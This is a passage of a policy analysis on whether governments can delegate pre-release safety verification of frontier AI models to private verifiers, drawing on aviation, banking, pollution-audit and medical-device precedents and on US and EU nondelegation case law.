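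By then the FAA had taken back one of Boeing's delegated powers. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead. Boeing's designees kept many of their other functions, which the FAA would have struggled to take over.

In September 2025 the FAA returned part of this power to Boeing, and the two began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The arrangement could also help the FAA measure Boeing's leniency. If similar aircraft came off the line each week and FAA inspectors found many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff did in theirs, Boeing's staff would probably be missing or excusing some.

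The MAX crashes led the FAA to change its terms for delegation, but the agency has meanwhile extended delegation in other areas. An order from November 2025 will gradually shift work from individual designees to organisations, because the agency finds organisations more efficient to manage (NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025)). The order also lets approved airlines, flight schools and similar businesses test pilots and other aviation workers (the FAA's *Airmen Certification Organization Designation Authorization (AC ODA)*).

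### How far the comparison with AI holds

An authorised review unit at Tern Labs would face pressures similar to those at Boeing. Its members would know the model well and depend on the company for their pay, and a rival's launch could make any delay expensive. Like Boeing's engineers in 2016, Tern Labs' developers might change the product after officials had stopped looking at it closely.

The largest difference is that aviation designees usually apply detailed standards that the FAA has already written. The FAA does not let them decide how to treat technology that the standards don't cover. Most of the hard questions about a frontier model are ones that no existing standard covers. An AI regulator that copied the FAA's division of work could let Tern Labs' unit confirm that testers had made all 200 attempts and recorded them correctly, but the regulator itself would have to decide whether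 four failures amounted to "real help".

Even aviation's numerical standards leave room for judgment. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure could be no higher than one in 10 million. Boeing's assessment included a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the chance of the system itself failing could be as high as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not a standard way to show compliance. Without a settled way to estimate such probabilities for AI models, a questionable assumption would be even harder to challenge.

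Aviation also has much better data on failures than AI does. Airlines fly millions of times a year, crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can usually recover recordings from the aircraft. If criminals used Tern 4 to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might never learn that the model was involved. Aviation regulators learn partly from fatal accidents, and 346 people died before regulators corrected MCAS. Learning this way would be unacceptable for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people at once.

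The MAX took about five years to certify, so the FAA had time to notice its mistake, but it did not. Frontier AI models are released so often that an audit every two years could miss several generations. Oversight of AI would be simpler in one way, because every copy of a model's weights is identical. A regulator would not need an equivalent of the airworthiness certificate to check each copy for manufacturing defects, but it would still need to check that the developer had switched on the right safeguards for each product.

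Aviation authorities also agree to accept much of each other's certification work, so an error by the FAA can spread to other countries. Regulators in those countries can still act on their own, and China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. AI regulators have no comparable system of mutual recognition, though a foreign government could still block a model that ran on its developer's servers.

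## Banking, medical products and pollution audits: what delegated checking did to the results

Research on bank lending and industrial pollution offers better evidence of how often reviewers skew their findings than an accident investigation, which can explain only how one approval went wrong. In both fields, researchers have compared what a firm or its auditor reported with what turned out to be true. The results of delegated checking are harder to measure for medical products, but they bear on two proposals for AI: having private verifiers compete for clients, and assessing the developer instead of each model.

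### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. International rules agreed in Basel in 1988 sorted loans into broad classes, gave each class a risk weight, and required capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. Ordinary business loans had a weight of 100%, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital, regardless of how financially sound the borrower was.

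A second version of the rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the weights with their own models. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Banks prefer to hold less capital, so they benefit from a low estimate. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) gives an example in which cutting a borrower's estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% lowers the weight by about 30 percentage points. On a €10 million loan, that would free €240,000 of capital.

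Supervisors had to certify each model, and a bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model predicted defaults accurately. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, only 45 applied, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose models were still waiting for approval. The banks reported estimates for both groups. Behn and colleagues compared the two using data from 2008 to 2012.

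| | Bank's estimate determined the capital | Portfolio awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults on loans where a low prediction reduced the capital they had to hold, yet more of those borrowers defaulted. The two groups of loans were not identical, because banks had moved the portfolios they knew best to the new system first. Behn and colleagues therefore also compared estimates for the same company in the same year, and the gap remained. Depending on the method, the estimates were 22% to 45% lower where they determined required capital.

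Interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than reported. They charged more for the loans they had reported as safer, even when the borrower was the same. This evidence is weaker than the rest because interest rates were available for only a small part of the sample, and a bank can also charge more where it faces little competition. But weak competition would not easily explain which estimates were wrong. Under the Basel formula, lowering an estimate saves the most capital when the borrower looks safe. For borrowers with below-average estimates, the banks' underprediction was about one percentage point worse where the estimates affected capital requirements, while riskier borrowers showed no significant difference. Behn and colleagues' 2021 version of the study also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

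The estimates that determined capital were too low in every year, through both a recession and a recovery. Estimates for loans awaiting approval were slightly too high in most years, but their average error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against the explanation that banks were merely being cautious about loans awaiting approval in order to win over the supervisors. Rigid rules that stopped banks from correcting bad models do not seem to explain the results either, because the mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse at banks that had more freedom to estimate the inputs themselves.

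In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an output floor in response to wider doubts about banks' models, not just this study. A bank's total risk-weighted lending under its own models may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must count €72.5 billion. Like the cap in the theory of delegation, the floor limits what a bank can gain by understating its risks, even if supervisors don't detect it. But it also penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate, and it doesn't stop a bank from understating risk while its total stays above the floor.

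An AI developer's safety case can depend on similar estimates. Tern Labs might put the yearly chance of a disastrous attack using Tern 4 at 1% in an internal planning memo and at 0.1% in the document that determines whether it can launch. A regulator could look for figures that, like the banks' interest rates, would cost the company money if they were wrong. These might include the insurance cover it buys or its budget for responding to incidents. Researchers could check the banks' predictions within a few years because thousands of companies default on loans, but catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check a developer's estimate that way.

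### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A bank that rates its own loans has a conflict of interest, and hiring an outsider does not necessarily remove it. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could remove those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

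Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
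- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The less accurate half earned 35,000 or 40,000 rupees per audit, and the more accurate half earned 52,500.

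Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old system. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

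The four changes together reduced such false readings by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, the factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories under the old system, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower if the influence of a few extreme readings is limited. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

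The improvement might owe more to adequate pay than to who chose the auditor. The new fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and it covered the cost of actually taking the measurements. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one.

The experiment cannot settle this, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor could keep the fee and invent the readings if nobody repeated them, and an auditor who expected back-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories did the hiring. There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, since the pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. A law that copied only the random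 assignment might achieve much less.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as in Gujarat's old system. Officials could order repeat assessments, but the bill does not require a random sample of them.

The cluster of readings just under the limit suggests another way to find lenient verifiers. If the rules allowed up to four successful attacks in 200 attempts, and verifiers at different companies kept reporting exactly four, officials would have good reason to suspect leniency before re-testing any models. But they would need many reports to see such a pattern, and a handful of developers would take years to produce them.

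### Europe's competing certifiers

Auditors in Gujarat competed for factories within one state, whereas makers of riskier medical devices in the European Union can choose among certifiers in many countries. These certifiers, called notified bodies, are mostly private companies that national governments have designated for the job. A certificate from any of them lets the manufacturer sell throughout the EU, so a lenient certifier in one country can endanger patients in all the others.

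Around 2000 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) began filling some of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone. It kept the purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. PIP had hired a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* records that TÜV announced every visit in advance, never inspected PIP's business records and never ordered an inspection of the implants. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

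A German patient sued TÜV, and the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. It left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. French courts then disagreed. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) reports that a court in Versailles cleared the company in January 2021. Four months later, a court in Paris held it partly liable because some evidence could have led it to do more from September 2006.

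TÜV says that a sophisticated fraud deceived it, and the French criminal courts treated TÜV as one of PIP's victims. This is a serious objection to using the scandal as evidence against private certifiers. A government inspector who announced each visit and read the same false documents would probably have missed the fraud too. The scandal is better evidence of the risk of checking a company's paperwork without ever testing its product.

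A 2012 sting by reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph provides more direct evidence on competition. The reporters invented a hip implant based on one that its maker had recalled worldwide, and wrote in its file that it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. They took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reported that notified bodies competed on price, speed and promised rates of success, and that certificates cost between €2,750 and €50,000. Only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. One notified body changed its fee depending on whether the device passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*.

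The sting did not show how common such behaviour was. There were more than 70 notified bodies, and the reporters may have picked likely offenders. The Hungarian Government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* said that no notified body in Hungary had issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer. But a manufacturer with a bad device can shop around as the reporters did, and it needs only one lenient certifier.

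After the PIP scandal, national authorities and the European Commission began auditing notified bodies together. *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reports that they had audited 12 by October 2013, and that at least five had faced sanctions. All five had been officially designated. The Commission soon made joint assessments compulsory, and the EU adopted a stricter regulation in 2017. According to *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, the regulation bans notified bodies from selling advice about a device they are assessing and requires national authorities to review those bodies' judgments of clinical evidence.

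Stricter rules left Europe with fewer medical device certifiers, known as notified bodies. There were 75 in 2013, but only 37 had full approval under the new regulation by January 2023, according to *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*, which also reports steep cost increases for manufacturers. The number of approved bodies had risen to about 53 by October 2026.

The quality of notified bodies' decisions is still in doubt. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that EU expert panels found critical flaws, such as studies with too few patients, in clinical evidence that notified bodies had accepted. All the products went on sale anyway, because the panels can only advise. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to oversee notified bodies more closely, but also to reduce unannounced audits, one of the checks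 that PIP never faced.

Under the July bill, the same official would license every AI verifier, so Tern Labs could look for a more lenient verifier but not a more lenient government. The shortage of notified bodies after 2017 is also a warning against licensing weak verifiers at first and planning to raise the standard later.

### Clearing the company instead of the product

The FDA's rules for medical devices date from 1976 and assume that products change slowly, but medical software can change every few weeks. In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, in which it would assess how well a company developed and monitored its software. A good result might earn the company's products a shorter review, and some low-risk products might not need one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI companies instead of individual models rests on a similar idea.

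More than 100 companies applied, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and the FDA chose nine. RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health* lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA chose only nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions.

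FDA staff visited each company and studied how it handled complaints, software defects, security and updates. From these visits, a public workshop and published research, they collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance. They did not set the criteria in advance because they wanted to learn which ones were useful, so the first appraisals were too vague to support a decision about a product.

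The agency then tested the appraisals in two ways. First, it took old applications and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Medium-length summaries worked worst, because they raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either the full report or a short statement that the company had passed, which they would accept without further checks.

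In the second test, staff prepared mock applications under the new system and compared them with the ordinary review of the same products. The mock applications did not affect the real decisions. The test produced little evidence because the FDA had limited it to one legal route for new kinds of device, and the nine companies had few suitable products. The agency also could not make the companies provide more than the law already required.

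The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the system was not practical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. It also found that a company appraisal could not replace specific reviews of cybersecurity and clinical performance for all moderate-risk products. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk products. The FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

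Supporters can reasonably say that the pilot never gave the idea a fair test, because nine volunteers with a few products between them could not show whether well-run companies make safer software. Silverman, who used to run the FDA's compliance work on medical devices, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves a second look and more support from Congress. However, the finding about cybersecurity and clinical performance is harder to attribute to the small sample. A careful company can still build a product that gives the wrong diagnosis, and a reviewer can only find that out by examining the product.

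Frontier models are novel almost by definition, and their risks are the reason for reviewing them. A single appraisal of Tern Labs could show, for several models, whether the company protects its weights, keeps honest test records and responds quickly to incidents, but not whether Tern 4 helps people break into networks. The July FRONTIER Act relies on assessments of the company on a fixed schedule, so the FDA's experience supports adding a separate test of each new model.

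### Which features went with honest results

The German and Indian studies observed the same organisations under different incentives. Banks estimated defaults fairly accurately when their capital requirements did not depend on the estimates. Audit firms reported more truthfully at factories that could neither choose nor pay them. The firms had the same skills and reputations in both situations, so an AI law that licensed only competent, respected verifiers could still get bad reports if favourable reports paid better. Boeing's designees and FINRA's leniency towards its members fit the same pattern, though neither case offers such a clean comparison.

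Official approval in advance was a poor predictor of honest checking. Supervisors had certified the banks' models, Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors, and governments had designated the notified bodies. Officials could withdraw these approvals, but they seldom had an independent measurement they could use to judge when they should.

Reviewers also have much less reason to be careful if they expect such a measurement to expose their errors only years later, if at all. An auditor in the Gujarat experiment could expect someone to repeat a reading within a couple of weeks. A bank's estimate covers a year, and a single default does not prove it wrong. PIP used industrial silicone for about a decade before anyone caught it.

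An accurate report does little good if nobody acts on it. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories, so the factories had reason to fear a bad reading. Europe's expert panels, by contrast, could not stop any product, even when they found serious flaws.

Only the Gujarat study was a randomised experiment, and it involved small and medium-sized factories, mostly in textiles. Its 80% fall in false reports does not predict results for AI. Loan defaults, air pollution and the type of silicone in an implant are also facts that a second person can check. Repeating the 200 attacks on Tern 4 could expose a verifier that had hidden some of the successes, but not one that had reported all four and generously decided that they did not amount to "real help".

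## Whether the law allows release decisions to be delegated

The FAA can let Boeing's employees approve parts of an aircraft because federal law already requires those approvals. No federal law requires approval before a developer releases an AI model, so the US government has little release authority to delegate. Congress could create that authority and delegate part of it to private bodies, but the courts would require a public agency to stay in charge.

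### What officials can do without a new law

A president cannot set up a licensing system by executive order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Officials who want to stop the release of a model therefore need authority under an existing statute.

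Export control, which officials used against Fable 5, is the strongest candidate for a legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions in court. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

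But export controls do not cover sales to Americans inside the United States. If Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the customer receives only answers and the weights stay on the developer's server. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, the Commerce Department had generally treated using a remote server as different from exporting the software on it. The Fable 5 controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to consider the question.

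A permanent licensing system based on export law would be easier to challenge. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. Control over every major AI release would probably be such a power.

Export rules are even harder to apply to open-weight models, because they generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. Blocking a developer from publishing the weights would also raise a free-speech question. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but whether it protects model weights is unsettled.

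Other powers are weaker. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training and tests, but this didn't let the government stop a release. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from companies that follow approved standards. That would influence only developers that want federal contracts.

A developer that releases its own model today is therefore not using government power. The constitutional limits on delegation don't apply to the September accord, or to the standards authority that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning, as long as joining and complying remain voluntary. Those limits would apply if Congress made a private body's decisions binding.

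### Coal prices and late trains

The private nondelegation doctrine bars private bodies from exercising federal power without government control over them. It rests partly on the separation of powers, since the Constitution gives federal power to Congress, the president and the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that it also draws on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because a company's competitors might not judge its business fairly.

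In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on hours and wages that bound smaller producers. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form". Tern Labs would have the same complaint if Google and OpenAI could set binding limits on it.

Congress then changed the law so that boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). The producers still had a financial interest in the outcome, but a public body now made the decision.

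The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, tested an arrangement between these two. A 2008 law told Amtrak and a federal agency to write punctuality standards together, with an arbitrator to settle disagreements. Freight railways objected because the standards affected how they ran their tracks. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that a private company could not share power equally with an agency. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it considered Amtrak part of the government, regardless of how the statute described it. The D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down again in 2016, partly because Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules. In 2018 it removed the arbitrator and let the rest of the law stand, so Amtrak could no longer force standards on the agency.

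The Supreme Court treated Amtrak as governmental partly because officials controlled its board and defined its mission. A court might treat an AI body the same way if the president appointed most of its governors. The private nondelegation doctrine would then not apply, but the governors might have to be appointed in the way the Constitution requires for federal officers. The board Thomas proposes would choose its own independent governors, so it would more likely count as private.

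### Racehorses and brokers

The most important current dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

At first the FTC could only check whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this made the authority, a private body, superior to the FTC. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, much as the SEC can change FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, both now accept the rule-making system.

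They disagree about enforcement. The authority can investigate people, search their premises and fine them without first asking the FTC. An administrative law judge and then the FTC can review a fine from scratch, but the fine takes effect immediately unless one of them pauses it.

The Sixth Circuit upheld this system in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Oklahoma had challenged the whole statute instead of a particular fine, so it had to show that the statute could never operate lawfully. The court gave the example of a jockey caught on camera whipping a horse too often, where the FTC could watch the same film and reach its own conclusion before the penalty became final.

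In June, Duncan (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. He compared the authority to a group of car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the police later reviewed every fine, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer. They fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined to review the decision.

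In August the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to settle the dispute. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) argued in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* that a private body can make what amounts to a recommendation if the agency can accept or reject it. The requests for review were still pending in early September.

FINRA's position is more secure because several appeals courts have upheld its relationship with the SEC. Duncan noted that the SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement and remove FINRA's governors for cause, and that the FTC has no equivalent powers over the horseracing authority. He left open whether FINRA is constitutional.

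In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that even FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision, since expulsion could destroy the firm's business while the review was pending. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue.

### The working test

The Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* gives the clearest guide to what an AI law would need. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises services in poor and rural areas, and a private corporation estimates how much the fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget and sets the final charge. The corporation may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. Anyone harmed by one of its decisions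 can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh. The court held that the corporation was subordinate to the FCC and that the arrangement was lawful.

The private body must therefore work under a public agency that can review the body's decisions and replace them with its own. A verifier could report that Tern 4 failed in four of 200 attempts and recommend that the agency find this did not amount to "real help", but the agency would have to be free to disagree.

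The agency would not have to disagree often, or perhaps ever. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the corporation's figures almost automatically. The Supreme Court answered that a recommendation needs an agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". It added that a high approval rate proved little, because officials might settle disagreements informally before the corporation submitted its figures. This reasoning is sensible, but under it an agency could probably sign every verifier's certificate unread and still satisfy the doctrine. The Constitution would then allow the company to make the actual decision, with the agency approving it only formally.

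Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* notes that the Supreme Court found no real private delegation in the FCC case, so it did not decide whether a special rule applies to such delegations. The Sixth Circuit also did not decide whether subordination is enough. It assumed so because both sides had accepted that test.

### Permission from Congress

An agency also needs Congress's permission to let outsiders make its decisions. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the FCC had let state regulators decide where telephone companies must share parts of their networks with competitors. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency can normally delegate decisions to its own staff, but not to outside bodies unless Congress has clearly allowed it. An outsider may have different goals, and the public may not know whom to blame for a bad decision. An agency can still use outsiders to gather facts and give advice.

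If Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to approve models and said nothing about delegation, the department could therefore hire METR to test Tern 4 and then adopt METR's recommendation. But it could not write a regulation that gave the decision to METR or to a unit inside Tern Labs. The FAA can use company designees because its statute expressly permits it, and an AI law would need a similar clause to allow the same.

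Congress would also be wise to say in the statute that the agency can overrule private reviewers. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could tighten its control over the horseracing authority through new regulations. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use regulations to change how Congress has divided powers.

Congress must also give the agency some guidance on how to use its own power. Courts usually accept broad instructions, such as a duty to set "fair and equitable" prices, so they would very probably accept an instruction to block models with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A state might not avoid these problems by creating its own AI body, since state constitutions place similar limits on private power.

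### A supervisor who answers to the president

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect the supervisor of a private body from political pressure by making that supervisor an independent agency, whose leaders the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. *Trump v. Slaughter* largely ended that option. On 29 June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that such protection for FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which had allowed this protection since 1935.

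The majority left room for a few exceptions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave the Federal Reserve as an example of a body whose offices might not carry executive power. An AI regulator that could block products and fine companies would have trouble qualifying for such an exception.

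Thomas's plan to rely on a private board for independence conflicts with the requirement that the board be subordinate to its supervisor. If Congress made it harder for the supervisor to overrule the board's refusals, the board would be better protected from politics, but the law would be more likely to be struck down in court. Congress could still require the supervisor to publish its reasons and let a court review them. That would make a politically motivated decision easier to challenge, although the president could dismiss an official who refused to make one.

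### Three possible statutes

The simplest statute would let Tern Labs sign its own release and let an agency recall the model. If the statute only required the company to declare that Tern 4 met a federal standard, it would be ordinary regulation, like the American system in which carmakers certify their own vehicles. Tern Labs would not be exercising government power, so the doctrine would not apply.

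The legal position would change if the law banned any release without a federal certificate and let a unit inside Tern Labs issue that certificate. The agency would then need the power to take a decision back before the unit's signature took effect. The Fifth Circuit might rule that a recall in April came too late.

It is less clear who would sue. Tern Labs would have no reason to object to its own certificate, and a hospital that feared a future attack would struggle to show an immediate injury. The doctrine protects companies from overly harsh private bodies much more than it protects the public from overly lenient ones.

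A second statute might make an industry body's refusal final. A body that Tern Labs' competitors helped run could then bar it from selling Tern 4, and no official could overrule the decision. Such a statute would almost certainly be unconstitutional under *Carter Coal*.

A right of appeal to an agency would help, but perhaps not enough. If the appeal took six months and Tern 4 had to stay off the market meanwhile, a rival might replace it before any official looked at the case. The Fifth Circuit objected to this kind of late review, but the Sixth Circuit might accept it if officials could suspend the refusal at once. In the safest version, the industry body would recommend a refusal and the agency would issue the order. In urgent cases, the agency could be allowed to issue a short temporary order itself.

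Under a third statute, a licensed verifier would certify Tern 4 and the agency would have ten days to approve the certificate. The statute would probably be valid if an official had to sign each certificate, even if officials never refused one.

The delegation's legality would be much more doubtful if the agency's silence counted as approval. Under the FCC's rules, the charge to telephone companies is similarly "deemed approved" after 14 days. The Supreme Court accepted this because the FCC had reviewed the figures and published the charge before the 14 days began, so the wait only gave it a last chance to change its mind. Under the AI statute, however, a certificate could take effect on the eleventh day without any official having read it.

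Congress could instead treat silence as a refusal, but an understaffed agency would then block releases by doing nothing. A better rule might let a named official extend the deadline once, with written reasons. The statute would also have to cover a verifier's refusal to certify the model. If Tern Labs could not appeal that refusal to the agency, the verifier would have the same final power as the industry body in the second statute.

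### The European rule

European Union law places stricter limits on how much judgment an institution can delegate. The leading case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that collected money from steel companies to subsidise imported scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill.

The European Court of Justice ruled that an institution cannot delegate a power it does not have, or free the delegate from rules that would bind the institution. The institution may delegate only clearly defined powers whose use it can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to the delegate. The High Authority, the institution in this case, had kept a right to refuse approval of some decisions, but the court held that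 this was not enough to make the delegation lawful.

American courts mainly ask whether the agency can overrule a private reviewer, while under *Meroni* the amount of discretion the reviewer has also matters. If the Commission had to approve models, it could probably let a private laboratory decide whether testers had carried out 200 attempts correctly. It would have more trouble letting the laboratory decide whether four failures meant "real help", even if the Commission could reject the laboratory's conclusion.

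The court has since applied the rule more flexibly. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), it let the EU's securities regulator impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The regulator first had to meet several conditions and consult other bodies. But it was a public agency created by EU law, so the case gives less support for delegating to a private verifier.

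*Meroni* does not stop developers from assessing their own models under the AI Act, because the EU has not claimed the power to approve each release. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Commission still makes the enforcement decision.

### Whether approval would protect the developer

Official approval does not normally protect an American company from lawsuits. Courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that the company was careful, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court let her keep her damages even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label.

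The court decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* differently, protecting the maker of an approved heart catheter, because the medical device statute forbids states to add their own safety requirements. That protection also depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had refused to protect the maker of a pacemaker part that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an older product, without fully reviewing its safety. If Congress copied the device law, a certificate for Tern 4 might therefore protect Tern Labs only if officials had examined the model thoroughly.

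In aviation, a manufacturer can be liable for a design the government approved. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an FAA type certificate did not by itself bar a claim that an aircraft engine had a defective design. The government has more protection. Under *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), crash victims could not sue it over the FAA's alleged carelessness in certifying aircraft. If an AI law also gave developers the protection in *Riegel*, people harmed by an approved model might be unable to recover from either the company or the government.

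A company that misled its regulator could benefit too. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients accused a consultant of lying to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that the patients could not sue under state law for fraud on the agency, because punishing that fraud was the FDA's job. An AI law should expressly remove any protection a certificate gives a developer that misled the regulator, for example if Tern Labs reported four failures when there were forty.

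Approval gives developers little protection from liability in Europe either. A new EU product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but not merely because an authority approved the product for sale. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so injured patients could use it against Tern Labs but the hospital could not.

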